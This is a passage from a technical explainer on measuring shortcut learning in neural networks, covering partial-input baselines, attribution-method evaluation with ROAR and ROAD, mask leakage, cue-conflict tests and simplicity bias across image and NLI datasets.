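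In one study, deleting the pixels that three common attribution methods ranked highest reduced the accuracy of retrained networks less than deleting random pixels. The rankings may have been poor, but the deleted areas may also have helped the networks.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, explain how deleting features can add information, using the task of deciding whether an object is on the left or right of a picture. A good attribution method marks the object, so ROAR replaces it with a plain patch. A network retrained on these pictures can then solve the task by finding the patch. Accuracy stays high, so ROAR gives the method a bad score even though it marked the right feature.

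They found the same problem in real photographs when they trained a network on CIFAR-10 masks alone, which showed which pixels had been deleted but contained no part of the photograph. With masks from one attribution method, accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with 85% for full images. The corrected ratio is about 0.93, even though the masks were supposed to contain no evidence about the class. A trained classifier had helped to produce the masks, so their shapes could reflect information the classifier had extracted from each image as well as the outline of the object.

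Rong and colleagues express the problem as an equation:

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

Here x′ is the altered image, C is its class and M is the mask. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The vertical bar means that whatever follows it is already known.

The left side, I(x′; C), is all the information about the class that a retrained network could get from the altered image. The researcher wants to measure I(x′; C | M), the information the image adds once the mask is known. I(M; C) is the information the mask alone provides about the class, and I(M; C | x′) is what the mask would still add once the altered image is known. If every deleted pixel has the same fill colour, a network can easily reconstruct the mask from the image. The last term is then close to zero, so nearly all the mask's information about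 the class is included in I(x′; C).

One remedy is to make the deleted pixels harder to find. Rong and colleagues replaced each deleted pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours and added a little random noise. Neighbours directly above, below or beside the pixel had a weight of 1/6, and diagonal neighbours 1/12. If neighbouring pixels were also missing, the researchers solved for all the missing values together.

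The new filling made ROAR's rankings of attribution methods more consistent. A good method should do well both when researchers delete the most important pixels first and when they delete the least important first. The rankings from these two deletion orders had a correlation of −0.01 with a single fill colour and 0.61 with the new filling. Researchers still use ROAD, a version of this remedy without retraining, for example in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026).

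Averaging the surrounding pixels is less promising for a mask that covers a whole cow or skin lesion, because it would fill the large hole with a smooth patch whose outline would probably still be visible.

### Why the same amount of masking can remove different amounts of information

Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, criticise ROAR for a different reason. They argue from the data processing inequality that blurring an attribution map, without using the image, the network or the label, can't add information about how the network makes decisions. If ROAR measured only that information, blurring shouldn't improve a map's score.

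Song and colleagues made 81 comparisons across three datasets, nine kinds of map and three amounts of deletion. Blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of them and the ROAD score in 78. The comparisons were not independent and some differences were small, but the direction was very consistent.

They also prove that a map can get a better score after losing all its information about the network. In their example, an image has two pixels, each randomly 0 or 1, and the label is the value of the first. The original map marks either pixel, depending on the network. A processing step makes the map always mark the first pixel. The processed map gets the best possible score because ROAR always deletes the pixel that determines the label. But the map is the same for every network, so it contains no information about any of them.

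Song and colleagues trace the effect in real images to the shape of the deleted area. Blurring makes the deleted pixels form larger blocks, and a block removes more information than the same number of scattered pixels. They demonstrated this on photographs of 200 bird species, using random deletions that involved no attribution method:

| Share of pixels deleted | Accuracy, scattered pixels | Accuracy, one rectangle |
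|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.56% | 65.86% |
| 50% | 70.99% | 28.15% |
| 90% | 61.95% | 5.33% |

Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so the remaining pixels can largely make up for scattered gaps, but a deleted rectangle can remove a bird's whole head. The critique shows that a better ROAR score doesn't prove that a map is more informative. It doesn't show that ROAR is useless, and Song and colleagues don't advise abandoning it. For shortcut tests, the percentage of the image covered is a poor measure of how much information is gone. A restricted model that scores well with 90% of the pixels deleted may still receive a recognisable picture of the bird.

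### Checks for leakage

The most direct check for mask leakage is to train a model on the masks alone, drawn in white on black. If the model scores above chance, the masked photographs contain at least one clue besides the background. In Meister and colleagues' gender experiment, for example, a model trained on silhouettes alone scored not far below one trained on scenes with the person blacked out along their outline.

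The researcher can't isolate the background's contribution by subtracting the mask-only score from the restricted model's score, because the mask and the background may help with the same examples. Suppose chance is 0.50, the masks alone give 0.65, and the masked photographs give 0.70. The background might add only 0.05 to what the mask provides, but it might also be enough to reach 0.70 without the mask.

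Randomising the masks can separate what a model learns from the background from what it learns from the mask's shape. The researcher gives each photograph a mask from another photograph chosen at random, regardless of class, so the shape of the mask no longer predicts the label. But a mask made for one cow may leave another cow's head visible. Applying both the original and the random mask keeps the animal hidden, but only weakens the link between shape and label. A single mask large enough to cover the animal in every photograph removes the link completely, but hides more of the background.

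A quick first test for traces of size and compression is to predict the label from each file's width, height and compression setting alone. If the score is above chance, these properties differ between the classes and could act as shortcuts. A score at chance doesn't rule out traces of earlier processing, since a file's current settings may not reflect its whole history.

If the classes differ, the researcher should equalise the images before making the restricted inputs. They should shrink every image to the same size, no larger than the smallest original, because enlarging small images would blur them. They may have to drop very small images from the dataset. Any cropping should come before masking, as in Ramos and colleagues' corrected procedure, so that the mask covers the same share of every image.

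Compression is harder to equalise, because saving every file at the same setting doesn't remove the traces of earlier compression. Stojnić and colleagues instead recompressed ImageNet at random settings unrelated to the class. An image's compression setting was harder to predict from the outputs of a network trained on these images than from those of a network trained on the original files, and accuracy was close to chance. This suggests the network learned little about the traces because they no longer predicted the label.

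Both models should use the equalised images. If only the restricted inputs are equalised, the full model can still use traces of size and compression, which lowers the ratio for reasons unrelated to the suspected cue. The restricted inputs should also be computed from exactly the images the full model receives, so that they can't contain information missing from the full inputs.

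## Why a high ratio does not prove that the full model uses the shortcut

When a restricted model nearly matches the full model, the suspected cue must be enough to predict most of the labels. Concluding that the full model relies on the cue requires the further assumption that, when several cues predict the label, training produces a model that uses the simplest one.

Without this premise, the full model might have learned the core feature instead, because its inputs contained that as well as the cue.

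### A model that ignores a useful shortcut

Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of cow and horse photographs. The background suggests the right animal in 90% of them. The animal's visible shape suggests the right one in 95%, because some animals are blurred or half hidden. If the two cues go wrong independently, the photographs divide up like this:

| Which cues suggest the right label | Share of photographs |
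|---|---|
| Both | 85.5% |
| Shape only | 9.5% |
| Background only | 4.5% |
| Neither | 0.5% |

The cues disagree in 14% of photographs, and the shape is right in about two thirds of those, so the most accurate rule is to always follow the shape. A full model that learned this rule would score 95%, and changing the background would never change its answer, so it would not rely on the background at all. A restricted model given only backgrounds would score 90%. The raw ratio is 0.95 and the corrected ratio is 0.89, which look like strong evidence that the full model uses the shortcut.

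The background could still affect the full model's confidence. If its probabilities were as accurate as possible, the model would assign its predicted label a probability of 99% when the cues agreed and 68% when they didn't, but it would predict the same label either way.

The ratio can be the same whether the full model relies on the shortcut completely or not at all. Suppose the background and the animal's shape each suggest the right animal in 95% of photographs. A full model that followed only the background and one that followed only the shape would both score 95%, so the ratio for the background would be 1.00 in both cases.

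### Why ratios are not shares

A corrected ratio of 0.89 doesn't mean that 89% of the full model's performance comes from the background. In the same example, the ratio for shape is 1.00, and the two ratios can't both be shares of one total because they add up to more than 1.

The same thing happens with real data. The accuracies that Zeng and colleagues report for filtered images give corrected ratios of 0.94 for high frequencies and 0.76 for low frequencies. These add up to 1.70 because high and low frequencies contain much of the same useful information. The ratios don't show which frequencies a network uses when it has both.

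### Changing the context to change the right answer

Srikanth and Rudinger tested reliance by editing the part of the input that the restricted model never saw. They chose examples from SNLI and δ-SNLI that either the restricted model or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, since these were likely to contain cues that give away the label. They rewrote the context by hand so that a different label became correct, and left the rest unchanged.

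One SNLI hypothesis, for instance, is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise she is walking the ox in a green field, so the label is "contradiction". In the edited premise she is on the ox's back in the Sahara, which changes the label to "entailment". A model that used only the hypothesis would give the same answer both times and get the edited version wrong.

They edited 300 examples from each dataset. One of them made the edits, and the other labelled the edited examples without seeing the intended answers. The labels and the intended answers agreed substantially. They then tested the full RoBERTa model without further training.

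| Dataset | Original label | New label | Full model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Entailment | Neutral | 76% |
| SNLI | Entailment | Contradiction | 76% |
| SNLI | Neutral | Entailment | 42% |
| SNLI | Neutral | Contradiction | 78% |
| SNLI | Contradiction | Entailment | 90% |
| SNLI | Contradiction | Neutral | 78% |
| δ-SNLI | Weakener | Strengthener | 76% |
| δ-SNLI | Strengthener | Weakener | 75% |

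The model correctly labeled about 73% of the edited SNLI examples, so it was clearly using the premise. A word-counting model given the full inputs scored only 16% on the SNLI edits and 24% on the δ-SNLI edits, so vocabulary alone was not enough to predict the new labels.

The model may still have used the hypothesis cues. It scored 91% on ordinary SNLI examples, so something made the edited ones harder. The cues may have led the model to predict the old label in some cases, or the new premises may have been unlike the photo captions in the training data. The 42% accuracy on changes from neutral to entailment is the most suspicious result, since those hypotheses still had any cues associated with the neutral label. But these edits could also be hard because entailment requires the premise to support every detail of the hypothesis. A good control would be to rewrite premises without changing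 the label and see whether accuracy falls as much.

Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a strong partial-input baseline shows that a full model might be ignoring the context, but can't prove that it is. Their results support this conclusion better than they support the unqualified claim in the paper's title that models don't ignore context.

Language models can often find the right answer to a multiple-choice question from the options alone. In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) tested 12 language models on 820 questions selected to detect reliance on this shortcut. They found no sign that the models relied on it when they could also see the question.

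### Predicting employment tribunal decisions

*Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria et al., 2026) measures both sufficiency and reliance using a single dataset. The researchers trained classifiers to predict whether a worker's claim succeeded, failed or had some other outcome in UK employment tribunals, which decide disputes between workers and employers. The classifiers used a short description of the claim and a summary of the facts. Both came from judgments written after the decision, so their wording could reveal the result.

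Their main classifier used the 5,000 most frequent three-word phrases. The language model DeepSeek flagged 200 of these phrases, such as "claimant failed to", as likely to give away the outcome. The researchers then trained and tested classifiers with and without those 200 phrases, measuring performance by macro-F1. The F1 score for a class is high only if the classifier finds most of that class's examples and is usually right when it predicts the class. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the three classes' scores, here out of 100.

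| Training text | Test text | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 62.27 |
| Only the 200 phrases | Only the 200 phrases | 56.07 |
| Full | 200 phrases removed | 60.85 |
| 200 phrases removed | 200 phrases removed | 61.62 |

A model trained on only the 200 phrases reached 90% of the full-text model's score. It also scored higher than specialist law PhD students, who scored about 51 from the same summaries and descriptions.

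The study's baseline always predicts the most common outcome. Losses made up 48.8% of all claims, so this baseline would have a macro-F1 of about 22 on a test set with the same mix. Random guesses in proportion to the class sizes would score about 33, because they get some of every class right and macro-F1 weights the classes equally. The corrected ratio is 0.85 with the first baseline and 0.79 with the second, so the phrases are highly predictive either way.

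Yet the full-text classifier's score fell by only 1.4 points when the phrases were removed from the test text. Watson and colleagues take this drop as evidence of reliance, but it is much smaller than the ratio might suggest. It may also be unreliable, because an accuracy of 62% on the test set's 1,128 claims would have a standard error of about 1.4 points. Testing the same claims both times removes some of that noise, and a paired bootstrap would show how much remains.

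Two other results suggest that the classifier used the phrases. Flagged phrases were more likely than others to have very large weights in the classifier, though a rare phrase affects few predictions even if its weight is large. Most of the standard classifiers also scored higher on the 289 test claims where human experts had noticed that the text revealed the outcome, but those claims may also have been easier for other reasons.

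### Why test-time ablation can understate reliance

Removing a cue from the test inputs may have little effect on a model's predictions if another cue provides the same information. Suppose summaries of lost claims usually contain both "claimant failed to" and "was not accepted", and a model predicts a loss whenever it sees either phrase. Removing either phrase alone barely changes the predictions because the other is still there. Testing each phrase separately would therefore suggest that the model uses neither, even though they are the only cues it uses.

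Watson and colleagues removed all 200 phrases together, which avoids this problem within their list. But the other 4,800 phrases could include giveaways that DeepSeek missed. When a law professor and a PhD candidate checked a sample of 30 phrases, DeepSeek agreed with the professor on 53% and with the candidate on 67%. The reviewers agreed with each other on only 73%, so it is often unclear what counts as a giveaway.

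The list also seems to include some legitimate information. One flagged phrase, "unauthorised deduction from", comes from the name of a type of claim about unpaid wages. A lawyer would know the type of claim before the hearing, and some types may succeed more often than others. This could raise the score obtained with the 200 phrases without any leak of the tribunal's decision.

The classifier trained without the phrases lost only 0.65 points, so the remaining text can replace nearly all of what they contribute. This result doesn't show how much the original classifier used the phrases, because retraining produces a different model that may have learned different cues.

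Test-time ablation can also overstate reliance. A model may make mistakes on an image with a blanked-out background simply because it wasn't trained on images like that. Replacing the background with one from another photograph is usually safer, since the foreground and the new background each resemble parts of the training images.

### Which cue networks learn when several would work

Experiments in which researchers controlled the cues give the missing premise considerable support. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) made training sets in which each of several cues alone predicted the label perfectly. In one set of simple pictures, for example, each of three classes had its own colour, shape, size and orientation.

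The researchers tested which cue the networks had learned by showing them pictures whose cues pointed to different classes. If a picture had the colour of class 3, the shape of class 2 and the size of class 1, the network's answer showed which cue it followed. All three types of network followed colour far more than any other cue. In two of them, the answers matched the colour almost every time and matched each of the other cues only as often as chance would predict. The order of preference was stable over ten random starts, and when colour was removed as a cue, the networks followed size instead.

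Scimeca and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the cues. Many more settings of a network's weights produce a simple rule than a complicated one, so training is more likely to produce a simple one. The experiment supports the premise, but it also shows that the ratio can't establish it, because four cues that each sufficed for a perfect score had very different effects on the trained networks.

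*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties of a cue. Predictivity is how reliably the cue indicates the label, and availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. A large patch of colour, for example, is more available than a small detail. The restricted model's accuracy depends mainly on predictivity, because the restricted input contains no competing cue. Availability matters more when a network could learn either of two cues.

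They tested this with artificial data in which a core feature predicted the label 90% of the time. A second feature was less predictive, but they multiplied its size in the input to make it more available. They then compared the trained networks' answers with those of the best possible classifier for the same data, because some use of a shortcut can be justified when it adds information. With enough amplification, the networks followed the less predictive feature more than the best classifier did. Linear models showed little of this bias, but adding a single nonlinear layer produced it, and deeper networks had more.

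Hermann and colleagues also derived a formula for a simplified nonlinear network with one layer of ReLU units. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger value of a × μ, where a is how strongly the feature appears in the input and μ is how far apart the two classes are on that feature. In their setup, μ increases with predictivity, from 1.28 for a feature that is right 90% of the time to 1.64 for one that is right 95% of the time. So in a version of the cow example that met their assumptions, the network would be more sensitive to the background if it appeared at least 1.3 times as strongly as the animal's shape. This figure isn't a threshold for real networks, and the experiments often used much larger differences, such as 32 or 64 times. But it shows how a full model could fail to learn the best rule even when that rule is clearly more accurate on the data.

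The same pattern appeared in images. When a coloured circle and a coloured square both predicted the label, the standard image network ResNet-18 relied on the larger shape, even when it was somewhat less reliable. In a dataset that shows birds against land or water, ResNet-18 relied on the background more than the background's predictive value justified. Making the bird larger, removing parts of the background or removing the background's colour each improved accuracy on birds shown against the wrong background.

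*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) measures availability in real datasets using the neural tangent kernel, which describes how training on one example changes a network's output on another. A network learns labels fastest when they align with the kernel's strongest patterns. On the same bird dataset and on a set of celebrity portraits, labels based on shortcuts had higher availability than the true labels. This evidence isn't fully independent, because Lim and colleagues identified the shortcut labels from a trained network's predictions.

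Their theory suggests that the restricted model's learning speed might be a useful clue to whether the full model relies on the shortcut. If one model learns to classify images from the background in one epoch, and another needs twenty epochs to learn from the animal with the background hidden, a model trained on full images will probably learn to use the background first. But slow learning could also come from the transformation used to restrict the input or from the starting weights, so speed is only a hint about reliance.

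### Networks that follow texture over shape

Conflict tests show directly what a trained model does when two cues suggest different labels. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognise four shapes that usually came with matching textures. After ordinary training, a small convolutional network scored 89.4% on pictures whose texture matched the shape, but 5.6% when the two conflicted. It chose the texture's label in 87.9% of conflicts.

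Another copy of the network was first trained on random textures, before texture became a reliable cue. It scored 87.7% on matching pictures, close to the earlier copy's 89.4%, and 81.2% on conflicting ones. Dividing a texture-only model's accuracy by either 89.4% or 87.7% would give nearly the same ratio, even though the earlier copy mostly followed texture and this one mostly followed shape.

In another experiment, Park and colleagues laid textures over CIFAR-10 photographs and varied how often the texture matched the object's class. They trained simple classifiers on raw pixels and on the outputs of six fixed, pretrained networks. The results below are averages over all seven kinds of input.

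| Textures that matched in training | Accuracy when texture matches | Accuracy in conflicts | Texture's label chosen in conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 57.9% | 56.9% | 4.9% |
| 25% | 72.0% | 55.2% | 9.9% |
| 50% | 84.0% | 50.8% | 18.3% |
| 75% | 91.3% | 44.9% | 29.3% |
| 100% | 100.0% | 11.4% | 85.5% |

When 75% of textures matched, a model that recognised textures perfectly and ignored the objects would have scored 75%. On test pictures with the same mix, the full classifiers would have scored about 80%, the weighted average of 91.3% on matching pictures and 44.9% on conflicting ones. The corrected ratio would be 0.93, yet when texture and object conflicted, the full classifiers chose the object's label much more often than the texture's.

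Training the whole network gave the opposite result. With 75% of textures again matching, two networks chose the texture's label in an average of 74.7% of conflicts and the object's label in 8.8%. A perfect texture-only model would still score 75%, because that limit depends on the data and not on how the full model learned.

Reliance can also change quickly. Networks that had trained with uninformative textures chose the texture's label in 6.8% of conflicts. After one more epoch on pictures with highly predictive textures, they chose it in 82.7%. Researchers therefore need to test the final version of a model, after any fine-tuning.

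These experiments used artificial textures, which may be easier to learn than natural cues. They show that networks can rely on a shortcut instead of the core feature, but they don't measure how often this happens in ordinary datasets.

### Disagreements about how to measure reliance

The best-known conflict test, which Geirhos and others published in 2019, uses images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Networks trained on ImageNet often chose the texture's label, while people more often chose the shape's. Researchers have since disputed what this result shows.

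*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the test's pictures don't show both cues clearly. When ImageNet networks could choose from all their usual classes, they identified the shape in only 4% of cases and the texture in 21%. Most answers matched neither cue. The test's usual score leaves those answers out, because it divides shape answers by the total of shape and texture answers. As Kim and colleagues point out, a model with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%. Researchers should therefore report how often a model follows the shortcut, the core feature or neither.

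A conflict test also measures something narrower than reliance, because it only shows which cue a model follows when two disagree. In ordinary pictures the cues usually agree, and a model may need both. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, used test-time ablation instead. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut each picture into a 6-by-6 grid and shuffled the pieces. They concluded that such networks rely mainly on local shape, the outlines of an object's parts. A ResNet-50 with more modern training kept 62% after the same shuffling, so the result depended heavily on the training method.

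Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, object that shuffling may simply destroy more information than smoothing. They measured the damage from each transformation with a fixed set of hand-designed image features. For each version of the pictures, they calculated J, the spread between the averages of different classes divided by the spread within classes. The damage is then:

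SDI = 1 − J_transformed / J_original

An SDI (Semantic Degradation Index) of 0 means that the classes are as easy to separate as before, and higher values mean more damage. When Jiang and colleagues compared blurring with shape distortion at similar SDI values, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring. This reverses the earlier conclusion and suggests that the networks rely more on texture.

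The matching doesn't entirely explain the reversal, however. Jiang and colleagues also replaced shuffling with smooth warping, which may leave local shape more intact. Their damage score depends on which image features they chose, although three alternative measures gave broadly similar trends. The safest conclusion is that two ablations can't be used to rank two cues unless the ablations remove similar amounts of useful information. Testing a single suspected cue avoids that comparison, but the ablation still has to leave the core feature intact.

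### Combining the ratio with tests of the full model

The table below uses the cow example to show what the other tests add. It compares three possible full models. The first always classifies by the animal's shape, the second chooses at random between shape and background when they indicate different labels, and the third always classifies by the background. The ablation replaces each photograph's background with that of another photograph chosen at random.

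| | Follows shape | Picks at random in conflicts | Follows background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 92.5% | 90% |
| Corrected ratio for background | 0.89 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Background's label chosen in conflicts | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Accuracy lost in the ablation | 0 points | 20 points | 40 points |
| Accuracy where the restricted model is wrong | 95% | 47.5% | 0% |

The ratio barely distinguishes the three models, and ordinary noise could hide the differences. The other tests separate them completely.

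The method in the last row requires no new data or training, only both models' answers to the same test examples. Photographs that the restricted model gets wrong mostly have misleading backgrounds, such as a cow on a beach, so they serve as a natural conflict test. Examples where the restricted model is confidently wrong are best, because a low-confidence answer may mean only that the cue is missing. Some of these examples will have incorrect labels, so somebody should check a sample by hand.

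The two accuracies set a minimum for this figure. Even if the full model correctly answers every example that the restricted model does, its extra correct answers must come from examples the restricted model got wrong, so its accuracy on those examples is at least (A_f − A_r) / (1 − A_r). For Srikanth and Rudinger's models, this minimum is 70% on SNLI and 49% on δ-SNLI. When the ratio is close to 1, the minimum is close to 0, so the actual figure could be almost anything and researchers have to measure it.

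Agreement on correct answers is much weaker evidence. In the cow example, the model that ignores the background gives the same answer as the restricted model 86% of the time, because both are usually right. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, reports that language models are much more accurate on questions they can also answer from the options alone. The models may be using the options as a shortcut, but those questions may also be easier. In Srikanth and Rudinger's study, the full model was generally more confident in the correct label than the restricted model, which suggests that the premise helped even on examples that both models got right.

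Similar overall scores are also weak evidence of agreement, because they could come from different sets of correct answers. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) reports that some language models scored about the same on graduate-level questions with and without the question text, and suggests that they may have relied on cues in the answer options. That is plausible, but if a model got 40% right each way, the two sets of correct answers might overlap completely or hardly at all.

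It makes sense to calculate the ratio first, then compare the two models' answers, and then make conflict examples for the cues that still look suspicious. Test-time ablation also helps when the cue is easy to swap between examples. If the ratio is high but the full model rarely follows the cue on conflict examples and loses little performance in the ablation, the dataset permits a shortcut that this model mostly doesn't use. If the model usually follows the cue on conflict examples but loses little performance in the ablation, a second cue is probably providing the same information, and the researcher should remove both together. If the model rarely follows the cue on conflict examples but loses a lot of performance in the ablation, this suggests that the ablation damaged the core feature or made the inputs look strange.

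Researchers should repeat these tests on several training runs, because networks trained in the same way can differ greatly in how much they rely on a shortcut, as Murali and colleagues' networks did.

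## Why a low ratio does not show that shortcuts are absent

A corrected ratio close to 0 does not show that the dataset has no shortcuts or that the full model uses the core feature. The restricted input may lack half of a two-part cue, the researcher may have tested the wrong cue, or the restricted model may have been unable to learn the right one. A full model can also rely on a weak cue even when a better one is available.

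### Cues that work only in combination

Feng and colleagues built artificial datasets in which a shortcut gives away every label but a partial-input baseline can't find it. For the first, they copied each SNLI example three times, gave each copy a different label, and replaced its premise with the name of that label. Every hypothesis then appears once with each label, so a hypothesis-only model can't get more than a third right. A full model only has to read the premise. A premise-only model would expose this trick immediately, so their second dataset hides the label from both parts. It has one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis, and the pair determines the label:

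| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in premise | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C in premise | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E in premise | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each label appears once in every row and once in every column. A model that sees only the premise code A therefore cannot predict the label better than chance, because A occurs equally often with all three labels. The same is true of every other code word, so one code word carries 0 bits of information about the label, while a premise code and a hypothesis code together carry log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The corrected ratio is 0 for both the premise alone and the hypothesis alone, yet a full model can score 100% without understanding either sentence.

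The scores are exactly at chance only if the inputs contain nothing but the code words, as in the most extreme version of the dataset. When Feng and colleagues added the code words to ordinary SNLI sentences, a hypothesis-only model could still use telltale words such as "nobody", but the code words would not help it.

Photographs could have the same problem. Suppose one camera took the cow pictures in summer and the horse pictures in winter, while a second camera did the reverse. If all four groups are the same size, neither the camera nor the season predicts the animal alone, but together they predict it perfectly. A restricted model could find this cue if its input contained traces of both the camera and the season. However, it is hard to know which cues to combine, since 20 candidates make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

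### Joint cues in questions about pictures

Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, searched for such combinations in VQA v2, a large dataset of questions about photographs. They reduced each training example to the words in the question, the objects that a detection network found in the picture, and the answer. They then looked for groups of words and objects that occurred in about eight or more examples and had the same answer in at least 30% of them. For example, when the question contained "what" and "sport" and the picture contained a racket, the answer was "tennis" in 98% of cases. The rule fails when somebody asks which sport the field in the background is for.

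About 90% of the 1.12 million rules they found used both words and objects. This share exaggerates the importance of joint cues, because there are many more ways to combine words with objects than to combine words alone, and many rules differ by a single unimportant word. A question-only model scored 44.12% overall, slightly more than the 42.26% from a classifier built from the rules, so cues in the question alone were clearly useful too.

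To test whether full models followed the rules, Dancette and colleagues divided the validation questions into those that at least one matching rule answered correctly and those that every matching rule got wrong. UpDown, a standard model that takes both the question and the picture as input, scored 76.69% on the first group and 33.91% on the second. Some of this difference may arise because the second group had fewer questions with the easy answers "yes" and "no".

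One rule predicts "skateboarding" when the question contains "sport", "this" and "what" and the picture contains a skateboard. UpDown and another full model, ViLBERT, gave the rule's answer on all 31 validation questions it applied to, including the four where it was wrong. The question-only model never gave that answer and mostly answered "baseball" instead. Dancette and colleagues picked out this rule because it matched the full models so well, so it isn't typical, but it shows how a partial-input baseline can miss a shortcut that full models appear to use. A researcher who saw only the gap between the question-only and full models would credit these answers to a proper understanding of the picture.

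Wang and colleagues found a similar effect in image frequencies. An earlier method had removed one frequency at a time to measure its importance, while their search tested groups together. Both methods selected about 5% of the frequencies for each of ten ImageNet classes. An already trained network recognised 88% of airliners from the frequencies chosen as a group, but only 8% from those chosen individually. If recognising at least 60% of a class's filtered pictures counts as a strong shortcut, the group search found strong shortcuts in six classes and the earlier method found them in two.

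### Cues that nobody tested

A restricted model can only find cues that are in its input. To see what a hypothesis-only model was missing in real data, Feng and colleagues gave it one extra word, the last noun of the premise. Accuracy on SNLI rose from 70.10% to 74.6%. The hypothesis-only model had misclassified 29.9% of the examples, which had seemed too hard to solve without the premise. The 4.5-point gain equals 15% of those examples. If adding the noun also caused some new mistakes, the model with the noun got more than 15% of them right.

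In one example, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the noun was "camera". The hypothesis-only model answered "entailment", but the model that also saw the noun correctly answered "contradiction". The most similar training examples, judged by the model's internal outputs, included several premises about children smiling at a camera, each paired with a hypothesis about a child crying. The model could learn from these pairs to answer "contradiction" when "camera" and "crying" appear together, without knowing what the boy in the premise was doing.

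Feng and colleagues call this an artifact because a person would find the extra word useless. That description fits "camera" better than their other example, "train", which helped the model decide that a boy was playing with toys. A train can be a toy, so some of the 4.5 points may come from ordinary knowledge of word meanings.

The extra noun raises the corrected ratio from 0.67 to 0.75, closing about a quarter of the gap between the hypothesis-only model and the full model. One word can't convey the meaning of the premise, so the original gap did not measure how much the full model understood. Other unintended patterns could account for more of the gap, and no list of tests would cover them all. Feng and colleagues point out that anyone who could write down every necessary test would already have a set of rules that solved the task. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore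 context, but they don't* also notes that other artifacts may exist even when a baseline scores low.

### Restricted models that can't learn the cue

A restricted model may score badly because it trained for too short a time, or with settings that suited only the full inputs. Its architecture may also be too simple. For example, a model that gives each word a fixed score for each label and adds up the scores can't label all nine pairs of code words in Feng and colleagues' dataset correctly, even if it sees both words. Each code word occurs once with every label, so the differences between the correct label's score and the wrong labels' scores add up to zero across the nine pairs, and they can't all be positive.

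*SWAG* (2018) shows how much the choice of model can matter. It introduced a dataset of 113,000 multiple-choice questions, each with the beginning of a video caption and four possible endings. Usually one ending was real and a language model had written the others. *SWAG* generated far more endings than needed and kept those that a group of simple classifiers mistook for real ones, which lowered the classifiers' accuracy from about 60% to nearly 25%, the level expected by chance.

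fastText, a simple classifier based on counts of words and short phrases, then scored only 27–29% from the endings alone. The paper cited this as evidence that the dataset had few telltale words, although it acknowledged that subtler cues probably remained. A low score was to be expected, however, because the creators had chosen the endings to fool classifiers of roughly this kind.

*HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) repeated the test with BERT, which scored 74.8% from the endings alone and 86.7% with the context. The table compares three ways to calculate the corrected ratio. ESIM and the LSTM are older neural networks, and both represented words with ELMo, a pretrained system.

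| Restricted model, endings only | Full model | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|
| fastText, 26.9% | ESIM, 59.2% | 0.06 |
| LSTM, 42.9% | LSTM, 50.6% | 0.70 |
| BERT, 74.8% | BERT, 86.7% | 0.81 |

The first ratio compares a weak restricted model with a much stronger full model, a mistake that using the same architecture for both is meant to prevent. The LSTM's ratio was already high in 2018, even though its 42.9% accuracy looks modest. Matching the architectures would therefore have been a useful warning sign, but it would not have shown how much information the endings contained.

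BERT scored 60.4% even when Zellers and colleagues removed the context and shuffled the words of each ending, so the choice of words provided much of the cue. They also used BERT to select new wrong endings from the original language model's output, but BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75%, which suggests that BERT could recognise nearly everything the older model wrote. Researchers who keep relying on a low ratio need to repeat the comparison as better models appear.

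### Full models that rely on the weaker cue

A network may rely on a cue that is easy to extract even when another cue predicts the label better, so comparing the ratios of two cues can lead to a wrong guess about which one the full model uses.

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained small networks on strings of 32 binary digits. The first half of each string contained an easy feature that a single linear layer could extract, and the second half contained a harder one that depended on whether two values were the same or different. To measure reliance on one feature, they tested the network on data in which the other no longer predicted the label. The networks relied more on the easy feature even when it matched the label only 80% of the time and the harder one matched it 90% of the time.

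They used only 256 training examples, which may have made the harder feature difficult to learn. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes an experiment that rules out this explanation. Each input had one simple feature, a number from which a single threshold could predict the class with 95% accuracy. It also had many complex features, each of which predicted the class perfectly but had seven bands of values that alternated between the two classes. Networks trained on the complex features alone scored 100% on new data, but networks trained on all the features scored only 94.0–94.9%. Randomising the simple feature lowered their accuracy to about 50%, while randomising all the complex ones had no effect.

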